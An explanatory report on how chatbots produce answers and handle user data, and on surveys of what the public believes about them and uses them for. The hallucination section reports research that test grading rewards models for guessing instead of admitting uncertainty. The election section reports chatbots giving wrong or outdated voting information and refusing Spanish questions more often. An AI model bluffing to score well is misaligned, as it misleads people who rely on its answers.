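# Public misunderstanding of chatbots and its effect on trust

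## What is a chatbot, and what happens to a message sent to one?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The earliest, in the 1960s, followed scripts that programmers had written. The chatbots most people now think of, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on a large language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text. It produces an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from probabilities it has learned. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, put its users at 700 million by August 2025.

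The model and the chatbot are separate things. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that calculates with them. The chatbot is the whole service around the model: the app, the account, the store of past conversations, the filters, the search tools and the settings. Almost everything that happens to a user's data happens in the service, except during training, when some information from the data passes into the model itself.

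One message serves as an example throughout. A woman who has had a blood test types, "My ferritin came back at 12. Should I be worried?" Ferritin is a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored, and 12 micrograms per litre is low for an adult.

### What the model receives

The app sends her message over the internet to computers that the company owns or rents. Software there builds a longer text around it. The company's hidden instructions come first. They set the tone of the replies and may cover matters such as when to recommend a doctor. Any standing instructions she has saved come next, followed by notes from the memory feature (which stores facts about a user for later conversations) and the earlier turns of the same conversation. Her ten words come last and may be a small part of what the model processes.

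The model itself retains nothing from one reply to the next. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because the software resends the earlier turns with each new message.

What the software adds can change the answer a great deal. In a June 2026 demonstration, OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares two replies to a question about which flash equipment to buy for underwater photography. Without memory, the chatbot gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which items were compatible. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommended a particular trigger. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, but memory works the same way when the question is about a blood test. A stored note that the woman is pregnant would rightly change the reply about her ferritin, but a wrong or outdated note would change it too.

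### Choosing the next word

The model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The software then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again.

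Suppose the reply to the woman has reached "A ferritin of 12 is", and only three words could come next. The probabilities below are illustrative; a good model would give the right word a much higher probability because the test is so common. The software chooses a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1.

| Next word | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.80 | 0 to 0.80 |
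| normal | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| high | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

If the number is 0.87, the software adds "normal", and the model calculates what is likely to follow "A ferritin of 12 is normal". Phrases such as "for a healthy adult" get a high probability because they often follow sentences that begin this way. The resulting sentence is grammatical and reassuring, but false. If a thousand people sent the same question, about 200 of the replies would start incorrectly.

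The random draw explains why the same question can get different answers on different days, but the draw is optional. Lemley and Cooper describe greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from hardware quirks. Greedy decoding would produce "low" every time here. If the most probable word were wrong, it would produce that wrong word every time, so getting the same answer twice is poor evidence that the answer is true. Many current chatbots also generate intermediate steps before the reply, which can catch such errors, though the same procedure produces those steps.

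### Why a fluent answer can be false

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. One common explanation is that hallucinations result from next-word prediction. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, gives the example of a sentence about the year the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. If the preceding words are enough for the model to predict "1776", it reproduces a fact from its training data. Otherwise, it still produces a fluent continuation, which may be false.

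Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think that this explanation is incomplete. They point out that producing one word at a time does not by itself make human speakers invent things, and they trace the errors to two other causes.

The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn, whereas spelling does. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers also calculated a minimum rate for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

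The second cause is how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the average score. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the average for guessing becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, since developers tune their models to do well on those tests.

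For the woman with the blood test, this means that some parts of a reply will be more reliable than others, though all of it will read equally smoothly. Thousands of web pages give the normal range for ferritin. As with a birthday, probably far fewer give the waiting time at her local clinic or the result of an obscure trial of iron tablets.

### Training, post-training, web search and memory

Four processes can each put information into an answer, and only two of them alter the model.

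| Process | What happens | When | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model predicts missing words across a vast body of text, and software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions | Before release | Yes |
| Post-training | Developers train the model further, using example answers and ratings, to make it helpful and safer | Before release and for updates | Yes |
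| Web search | Software fetches pages and adds passages to the text the model receives | During a reply | No |
| Memory feature | Software stores facts about the user and adds them to later conversations | Between and during conversations | No |

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates pre-training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the blank almost at random. After millions of sentences, it predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely endings. Pre-training gives the model its command of language and most of its general information. At the end of this stage, the model can continue text but is not yet good at conversation. Post-training then teaches it to behave like an assistant, such as by answering the user's question and declining dangerous requests.

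With web search, the software might look up low ferritin, paste in extracts from a few medical sites, and have the model write a reply from them. The extracts can be newer than anything in the training data, and links let the user check the reply. The reply can still be wrong, because a page may contain errors or the model may garble a correct one. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of errors covers models both with and without search. The software may also use details stored in memory, such as a user's location or diet, to word a search query, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

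These differences matter when someone corrects a chatbot. If the woman replies that her laboratory uses another unit, her correction becomes part of the conversation's text, and the next reply can take account of it. The memory feature may also store it as a note. The model's weights do not change, for her or for anyone else. If the company later trains on her conversation, any effect will appear in a later version of the model, combined with the effects of a great many other conversations.

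### The stored copy

Once the answer is on her screen, the company also has a record of the exchange. The record can include the reply, files such as a photograph of the laboratory report, and details of her device and rough location. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes three types of data associated with language models: what users type and upload, what the system retrieves from documents and connected services, and what is public on the web. Her result is the first type if she types it, and the second if the chatbot finds it in an email account she has connected.

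Companies differ in what they do with conversations and often change their practices, but the record of a conversation generally goes through the same stages. It stays in the user's account, where she can reread it, until she deletes it or a time limit runs out. Automated checks scan it for abuse and danger, and the company may keep a flagged conversation longer or have a person review it.

People may read unflagged conversations too. OpenAI, for instance, says authorised staff or contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, which could include a medical test result.

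The company may also use the conversation to train a future model. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six large American developers as they stood in May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Many services offer a training opt-out, a setting that stops the company from training on the user's future conversations.

When the woman presses delete, the chat vanishes from her view at once, but removing it from the company's systems takes longer. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows up to 30 days, or longer if security or the law requires it or if the company has already separated the chat from the account. Her one message may also have become several records. A memory note reading "has low iron" is stored separately from the chat, so deleting the chat may leave the note in place. The photograph of the report may be in a separate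 file library. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a chat that human reviewers have read can remain for up to three years after the user deletes her activity, because Google no longer links that copy to her account.

### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

Whether deleting a chat keeps it out of training depends on when she deletes it. If she asks her question in March and the company starts training a new model in May, deleting the chat in April should remove it before the training begins. If she waits until June, the stored copy is deleted, but the new model has already trained on it. A training opt-out has the same limit. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that a user's data stays in models already trained and in training already under way.

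The company cannot simply delete the conversation from the model. In training, each passage shifts a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and the next passage shifts many of the same weights again, so the model has no separate entry for the conversation. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and erase it. The sure method is to remove the conversation from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

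In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) compare methods for removing data from a model with retraining the model without that data. A method succeeds only if the two resulting models are at least approximately indistinguishable. They write that exact success is rarely attainable at large scale and that much of what researchers call "unlearning" only suppresses certain outputs. Rewording the question or asking it in another language is often enough to bring back the supposedly forgotten material.

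It is harder to say how much of a single chat survives in the weights. Models sometimes retain passages from their training data and reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and used greedy decoding, it produced the text of the first Harry Potter book word for word. OpenAI tells users that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. This is correct in the sense that a model contains no file with the book in it. But it is too strong as an assurance that models cannot reproduce training text, even though the Harry Potter result concerns another company's model.

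A model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold 5.4 billion bits, or about 675 megabytes. Commercial developers train their models on far more text than the models could hold at that rate, so most of it can leave only general patterns behind. A famous book, which appears on the web in many copies, is more likely to be memorised than one private chat, and OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data to reduce the risk that its models will repeat passages from it. Still, Lemley and Cooper note that even model developers typically do not know which information a model has retained. The woman's chat has probably left nothing that anyone could recover,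 but the company would struggle to prove that to her.

### Three things to know and three things to trust

A person may not know how a chatbot works, what it is for, or what happens to the data, and can lack one kind of knowledge while having the others. A programmer who can explain random sampling may not know that a contractor could read her chats. A pharmacist who has never heard of a token may still have a good sense of which questions not to ask a chatbot. The purpose of a chatbot is perhaps the easiest of the three to get wrong, because the text box accepts anything. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for diagnosis or treatment, but they can still submit a question about ferritin.

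The word "trust" needs the same care, because a survey question about "trusting AI" can refer to the answer, the company, or the rules around both. The woman trusts the answer if she acts on it, for example by cancelling an appointment with her doctor. She can aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on a system where it is reliable and not elsewhere, and she can compare the reply with the range printed on her laboratory report. She trusts the company by typing in her result, and she has no comparable way to check what its staff and systems do with it.

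A user trusts the rules if she assumes that the law protects her chat as it protects her doctor's notes. That assumption is risky in the United States. King and colleagues describe a patchwork of state laws and narrow federal protections that leaves most of what people share with online services unprotected.

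## How many people know how a chatbot answers, and what do the others imagine?

Most Americans have heard of chatbots, and about half use them, but far fewer know how a chatbot produces an answer. When pollsters offered American adults four explanations in August 2025, only 28% chose the one about predicting words, and regular users did no better than everyone else.

### Who has heard of chatbots, and who uses them

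The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% had heard a lot about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 28% in August 2024. Another 43% had heard a little, and 13% had heard nothing.

In 2026, 49% of adults told Pew they use a chatbot, and about a quarter said they use one every day. In 2024 the figure for use was 33%, but Pew asked then whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the 2024 question but might say no to the 2026 one, so the true rise is probably a little larger than 16 percentage points.

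Age makes the biggest difference.

| Group | Heard a lot about chatbots | Heard nothing | Use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 13% | 49% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 5% | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 52% | 7% | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 35% | 11% | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Lower income | 36% | 20% | 41% |
| Middle income | 44% | 10% | 49% |
| Upper income | 59% | 4% | 66% |

Pew's tables divide people by income, not education. Income is only a rough substitute for education, though graduates earn more on average. Use differs by 25 percentage points between the upper and lower income groups, and by 43 points between the youngest and oldest adults.

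Only 18% of all adults, including the half who never use a chatbot, were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one. Among users, the figure was 37%. Including non-users also widens the age gap. About 30% of adults under 30 were highly confident, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over, but dividing by the share of each group that uses chatbots gives roughly 45% and 26%. Use alone does not explain the differences in confidence. Men and women were almost equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), yet 22% of men were highly confident, compared with 15% of women. Among non-users, 29% gave not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason, and twice as many said they were not interested.

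Survey questions about "AI" in general don't specifically measure familiarity with chatbots, because most people are probably not thinking of ChatGPT when they answer. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), a chapter of the same report, people named the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first for 29%, robots and science fiction for 8%, and search engines for 3%.

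Many people who don't consider themselves chatbot users also read text from a language model. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% read the summaries but don't use a chatbot. Another 10% were not sure whether they read them.

The public appears more familiar with AI when survey questions are worded more loosely. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans had heard at least "a moderate amount" about AI, and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. In Pew's survey, 48% had heard "a lot" about AI, which is compatible with the Annenberg result because "a lot" is a higher threshold.

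### Three British surveys, three answers

The choice of sample can matter even more than the wording. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, cite two national surveys. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 40% of the British public said they had used a large language model. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the BBC, 58% had used one, and 35% did so at least weekly. In Enock and Margetts's own survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025, 92.7% said they had used one. Their figures imply that about 68% of the whole sample used one at least weekly, nearly twice the Ipsos share.

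Recruitment is the likely reason for the gap. Enock and Margetts found their participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but it was not typical in other respects. Fifty-nine percent had a university degree, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. People who answer surveys online for money are also likely to have tried a chatbot. Growth over time cannot explain the gap, because the 2026 figure is lower than the one from December 2025.

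Pew recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses and interviews some members by telephone, so it should reach more people who spend little time online. However, only about 3% of the people it originally selects end up answering. Weighting corrects for differences Pew can measure, such as age and education, but people who agree to join a panel may be unusual in other ways. The American figure of 49% is still a much safer estimate of national use than the British figure of 92.7%.

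Enock and Margetts also found that weekly users with more education were more likely to use chatbots for practical tasks, such as writing text or looking up facts. Education made no such difference to social uses. Familiarity is probably much lower outside rich countries. Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026.

### What people choose when a pollster asks how a chatbot answers

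None of these surveys tested whether people understood the technology. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research tested this in an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country. The institute's analysis concentrated on attitudes, but it published the full data. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), the education researcher Punya Mishra used that data to examine what people knew.

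Asked what AI does when it responds to a prompt, 45% of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". A further 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

The script answer would have been right for the chatbots of the 1960s, and it still describes some simple customer-service programs, so people who gave it may have been thinking of a program they had used. It is harder to find a chatbot that fits the answer that a human writes the replies. That answer was about equally common across demographic groups.

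Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. About 30% of adults in the survey used chatbots at least sometimes, so there were probably around 700 regular users, too few to rule out a small difference in either direction. But the survey found no evidence that using a chatbot teaches people how one works. This is not very surprising, because the screen looks the same whether the words come from a database, a script or a calculation of probabilities.

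Frequent users did do better on another question, about how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent of all adults correctly said that it read huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates were also more likely than others to answer correctly. The youngest adults did best, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. Perhaps people who follow the subject learn the correct answer from news coverage, which often mentions the books and websites that companies train on but rarely explains how the software chooses the next word.

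Half of adults (51%) knew that an AI system hallucinates when it makes things up. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. People who did not use chatbots were slightly more likely to answer correctly than those who did (52% to 49%), but the difference could be due to chance. The question tested vocabulary as much as understanding, since a user who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant knows that chatbots make things up, even if she has never heard the term.

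### Nineteen users draw a chatbot

A multiple-choice question limits people to answers that a pollster has thought of. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead had users draw diagrams of how a chatbot handled what they typed. They interviewed 19 people in 2023, nine of whom had a technical background. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing Chat. Participants also went through some of their past conversations. The interviews were mainly about privacy, including whether people knew that they could opt out of training, but they are also an early record of users' mental models, the pictures of how a system works that people use to predict what it will do.

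Zhang and colleagues sorted the drawings and explanations into five models. Three are about how the chatbot produces an answer, and two are about how the company uses people's messages to improve the chatbot. Most participants therefore appear twice in the table.

| Mental model | What the person imagines | Participants | Of whom technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Producing an answer* | | | |
| Magic | A message goes in and an answer comes out | 4 | 2 |
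| Super searcher | The chatbot searches for keywords and combines what it finds | 8 | 1 |
| Stochastic parrot | A trained model produces the answer word by word | 6 | 6 |
| *Improving the chatbot* | | | |
| Quality indicator | Users' messages show whether earlier answers were good | 8 | 4 |
| Training data | Users' messages can themselves shape later answers | 10 | 5 |

People with the magic model had no explanation for what happens between the message and the reply. One person called it "some kinds of magic I don't know". With this model, the woman who asked whether a ferritin result of 12 should worry her would have no particular reason to expect a right answer or a wrong one.

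The super searcher was the most common model. Participants who held it thought the chatbot breaks a question into keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database drawn from it, and combines the findings. One imagined fixed rules that match keywords to databases, another thought humans helped produce the replies, and a third believed other users' conversations were among the material. If this model were right, the answer about ferritin would be about as reliable as the pages the chatbot had found. The model was wrong for most participants, who used a version of ChatGPT that answered from its training without searching, but it was partly right for the man who used Bing Chat, which did search the web.

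The third mental model is named after "stochastic parrot", a phrase that critics of language models coined in 2021. "Stochastic" means random, and the "parrot" is a system that strings words together without reference to their meaning. The six participants in this group described a single trained model that generates each word in turn, partly at random, which is roughly what happens. They did not necessarily share the critics' low opinion of chatbots. All six had technical backgrounds, but three of the nine technical participants held one of the other two mental models.

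People with the quality-indicator model believed that the company learns from their messages whether they liked the previous answer, and that the system then favours the kinds of answer users liked. This is partly true, since developers do use ratings in post-training, but it leaves out the possibility that the company also trains on the words of the messages. One participant could not see how the zip code she had typed could have any part in a later answer.

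People with the training-data model correctly expected that their words might influence what other people see, though half of them had no technical background and could not describe the training process. Two of the ten thought that training produced a personal model for each user. One of these two had noticed that the answers got much better during a conversation, but the improvement came from the earlier turns of that conversation, not from training.

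People who understood how a chatbot answers did not always understand how a company uses their messages. One of the six who described word-by-word generation thought the company used her messages only as a signal of quality. Of the eight super searchers, four expected the company to train on their words and the other four did not.

Nineteen people are too few to estimate how common each model is among the public. Some participants may also have come up with a model only because a researcher asked them to draw the process. One participant described a black box that uses computing power, then added that she had never thought about it before.

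### Chatbots that really do search

The super searcher model has since become more accurate, because chatbots have changed. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot, the chatbot that Microsoft builds into its Edge browser. The participants, who were 25 on average, came from a London university and had used other chatbots but not Copilot. They thought aloud while they used it to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend outing, and then told interviewers where they thought its answers had come from. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, so the interviews probably took place well before 2026.

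Most participants thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. One said, "I think what it's done is it's made its own search". Seymour and colleagues call this surprisingly close to the truth, because Copilot searches Microsoft's Bing and the model writes its reply from the results. The screen encouraged the idea by showing messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before the reply appeared.

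The participants widely agreed that Copilot chose its information by popularity, but they meant different things by this. Some meant the top results in a search engine, and others meant the sites with the most visitors. One thought a point about honey had appeared because everything written about honey mentions it, which is a fairly accurate description of how repetition in the training data makes a statement more probable. Another thought Copilot learned from earlier users' verdicts on its answers. Zhang and colleagues had heard much the same from people with the quality-indicator model.

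Comparing Copilot to a search engine is only partly accurate, and it led people to make some wrong predictions. Many participants expected the same question to get the same answer later, as long as the sources had not changed. That would be reasonable if the chatbot copied from its sources, but a model that picks words partly at random can give different answers from identical pages.

The participants also took citations as evidence that an answer was accurate, often without opening them. One woman asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. It gave a plausible list, but one of the links led to a health service page for a training course on talking to people in distress, which had "sage and thyme" in its web address. She at first trusted the link because it belonged to a health service. Even after noticing the mistake, she thought the list was probably right because it sounded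 logical. An irrelevant page in a list of search results is easy to recognise and ignore. Here Copilot had written the text and attached a source that did not support it, which someone who thinks a chatbot works like a search engine would have no reason to expect.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they build theories of how chatbots work by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by using chatbots and drawing conclusions from the results, and by comparing them with familiar objects. A search engine is an obvious comparison, since it also has a box for questions and returns information. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people about chatbots that have grown into collections of connected services, and identifies four mental models of these systems. A user may understand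 the language model quite well and still not know which other services the chatbot is using.

A wrong picture can also affect how people react when a chatbot behaves strangely. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people respond to nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science or long experience of chatbots treated these as errors and carried on. Novices tended to think the model had produced them of its own accord, which unsettled them and made them more afraid of AI in general. Experience seems to have helped here, although it did not help regular users choose the right answer in the Searchlight survey. People may learn from using chatbots that they malfunction without learning why.

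### Is "looking it up" a wrong answer?

By August 2025, when the Searchlight Institute ran its survey, ChatGPT and its main rivals could search the web, so some of the 45% who chose the database answer may have been describing what they had seen chatbots do.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that many popular descriptions of chatbots are true of one part, such as the model, but false of the whole. "Just a next-token predictor" correctly describes what the model does at each step, but it omits search, memory and other tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, in which a language model looks things up in the databases of the American National Center for Biotechnology Information by predicting the words of a query. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

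Lin is equally critical of the idea that a language model is a giant lookup table, since most of what a model writes recombines patterns from many sources. Even when a chatbot searches, it usually finds pages and then writes something new, rather than finding "the exact answer" and passing it on. The database answer is therefore still the worse of the two, mainly because of the word "exact". The question had no fully correct option for a current chatbot, which sometimes looks things up and always generates the reply.

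The wording of the favoured answer may have discouraged some well-informed people from choosing it, too. "Guessing" is a fair word for a random draw between "low" and "normal", but it suggests that the model has no basis for its choice. A programmer who knows that the probabilities come from extensive training, and that her chatbot usually searches first, could reasonably hesitate over all four answers.

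### How much of the 28% is luck?

The four answers add up to 100%, so the question apparently had no "don't know" option, and people with no idea, like the four in the magic group, had to choose one of the answers.

If everyone had guessed at random, each answer would have received about 25%. The correct answer received 28%, and the difference is within the survey's 3.2-point margin of error, so that figure alone doesn't rule out random guessing. But 45% chose the database and only 6% chose the human writer, so respondents can't all have been guessing at random.

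Some guessing is still likely, and its effect depends on how people guessed. If those who did not know picked evenly among all four answers, at most 24% of adults guessed, because a quarter of the guessers would have chosen the human writer, and only 6% of adults chose that answer. Up to 6% of adults would then have chosen the correct answer by luck, leaving at least 22% who knew it.

If people rejected the human writer as absurd and guessed evenly among the other three answers, up to 63% of adults could have been guessing, because the script received 21%. At that upper limit, only 7% would have known the correct answer and only 24% would have believed in the database.

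| How people without an answer guess | Most who could be guessing | Fewest who know the answer | Fewest who believe in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody guesses | 0% | 28% | 45% |
| Evenly among four answers | 24% | 22% | 39% |
| Evenly among three, rejecting the human writer | 63% | 7% | 24% |

The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that nobody sincerely believed chatbots follow a script, but the survey cannot rule it out. The share of American adults who knew in August 2025 that chatbots generate their answers word by word may have been well below 28%. It is unlikely to have been much higher, unless the wording kept many people who knew this from choosing the right answer. The figure for the database belief is just as uncertain, so a headline saying that nearly half of Americans think ChatGPT is a database would count many guesses as beliefs.

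A "don't know" option would help, and so would letting people choose more than one answer. Since people use mental models to make predictions, pollsters could also ask them to predict whether the same question will get the same answer tomorrow, or whether a link beside a claim means that the claim came from that page. Seymour and colleagues learned more from such expectations than from the label "search engine", which fitted Copilot well enough and would have been little help in predicting who would be misled.

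### Knowing, and claiming to know

Most surveys ask people how much they have heard about AI, how often they use it, or how well they think they understand it, but do not test what they know. Someone can have heard a lot about chatbots from alarming headlines or advertisements. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot, but that figure does not show what they had heard.

Self-reported use is also hard to interpret because people disagree about what counts as AI. Most of the participants in Seymour and colleagues' study considered the software that chooses videos on TikTok an "algorithm" rather than AI. One participant, who had just used AI on a laptop, said that AI was on her phone and not on her laptop. People like her could use AI all day and honestly report that they rarely use it.

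The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI and asked them to rate it themselves. Those with high test scores were more sceptical of advanced AI and wanted heavy regulation. Those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert had views closer to those of the low scorers, supporting regulation but more willing to involve technology companies. The same was true of frequent users and people who worked in the industry. This difference suggests that most self-described experts did not have high scores, although similar opinions do not prove similar scores. The institute also has a stake in the result, since it wants stricter regulation. Even so, the finding is a reason to be careful with surveys that use people's own ratings to separate the informed from the uninformed.

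## What do people think a chatbot is for?

Most products have an obvious purpose, such as a thermometer for measuring temperature. A general-purpose chatbot offers a text box and perhaps a few suggested questions, so its users largely decide for themselves what it is for. They often seem to do this by comparing it with whatever they would otherwise have turned to. The woman with the low ferritin result could use a chatbot in place of a medical encyclopedia, a well-informed friend, or a counsellor she can't afford. Each comparison brings its own expectations. She might assume that an editor has checked the chatbot's answers, as with an encyclopedia, or that it will keep her secrets, as a counsellor would.

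Looking things up is probably the most common use. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 American users of language models, conducted in January 2025 with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Sixty-eight percent had used a model like a search engine, to find facts quickly. Asked for their main purpose, 51% chose personal learning and planning, 24% work and 11% school. Only 9% chose social uses such as casual conversation and companionship.

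People can see a chatbot as having several roles at once, even if they think one is its main purpose. One participant in the interviews described below called a chatbot "a friend but like your personal assistant and mentor".

### A reference work

The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a journalism research organisation, held hour-long video interviews with 27 adults in the United States and 26 in India. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens while they asked a chatbot questions, then went back through old conversations. CNTI warns in *About This Study* that this method shows the range of people's experiences, not how common each one is. The interviews probably date from 2025, judging by the products CNTI mentions.

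Participants in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* generally liked chatbots and knew little about how they work. They also knew little about journalism, but judged it much more harshly. The paper describes people who distrusted most of the news media, yet gently corrected a chatbot when it got something wrong and kept using it. Well over half recalled at least one inaccurate answer. CNTI thinks some of this patience comes from the back-and-forth, since people can ask a chatbot to try again, which they can't do with a newspaper article.

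One Indian participant called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored, although a chatbot's answer, unlike a library book, has no author or date and can differ between readers. Many people in both countries took the links beside an answer as proof that it was accurate, and few opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The students who tried Copilot for Seymour and colleagues had reasoned similarly, although its links did not always support what it wrote.

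Participants did check some answers, usually because the answer contradicted what they already believed or because a mistake could have serious consequences. Some of those asking about their legal rights sensibly went on to government or law firm websites. Checking only surprising answers is less sensible, because false answers that match the reader's beliefs go unchecked. The most common way to check was to ask a second chatbot, which is a weak test if both chatbots use the same outdated page.

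Questions about voting rules have short, checkable answers, but the answers differ from place to place and can change between elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Before the November midterm elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register.

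The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found that a smaller share, 8%, were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, which could include the summaries above search results, and counted people who only planned to use it.

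People who ask chatbots about voting can get wrong answers. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search services commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit's founder gives the details in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

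Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

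Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a higher rate, with nearly a third of the voting answers in the study incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without being wrong, so the two results may not conflict.

If 12% of adults each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, roughly seven adults in every thousand would receive such an answer. The number could be lower, since some people who plan to ask a chatbot never do, and ChatGPT, the most popular one, made fewer errors than average. It could also be higher, since people may ask several questions. Many would presumably notice the mistake in time, but people who think of a chatbot as a reference work have less reason to check its answers.

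### A neutral adviser

Some of CNTI's participants valued chatbots because they saw them as neutral. Many Indian participants used them to escape bias in the mainstream media, and one chose Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. An American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so could not give biased information. Others worried that chatbots were biased, and CNTI found that neither group knew much about chatbot bias. CNTI does not estimate how many people hold each view.

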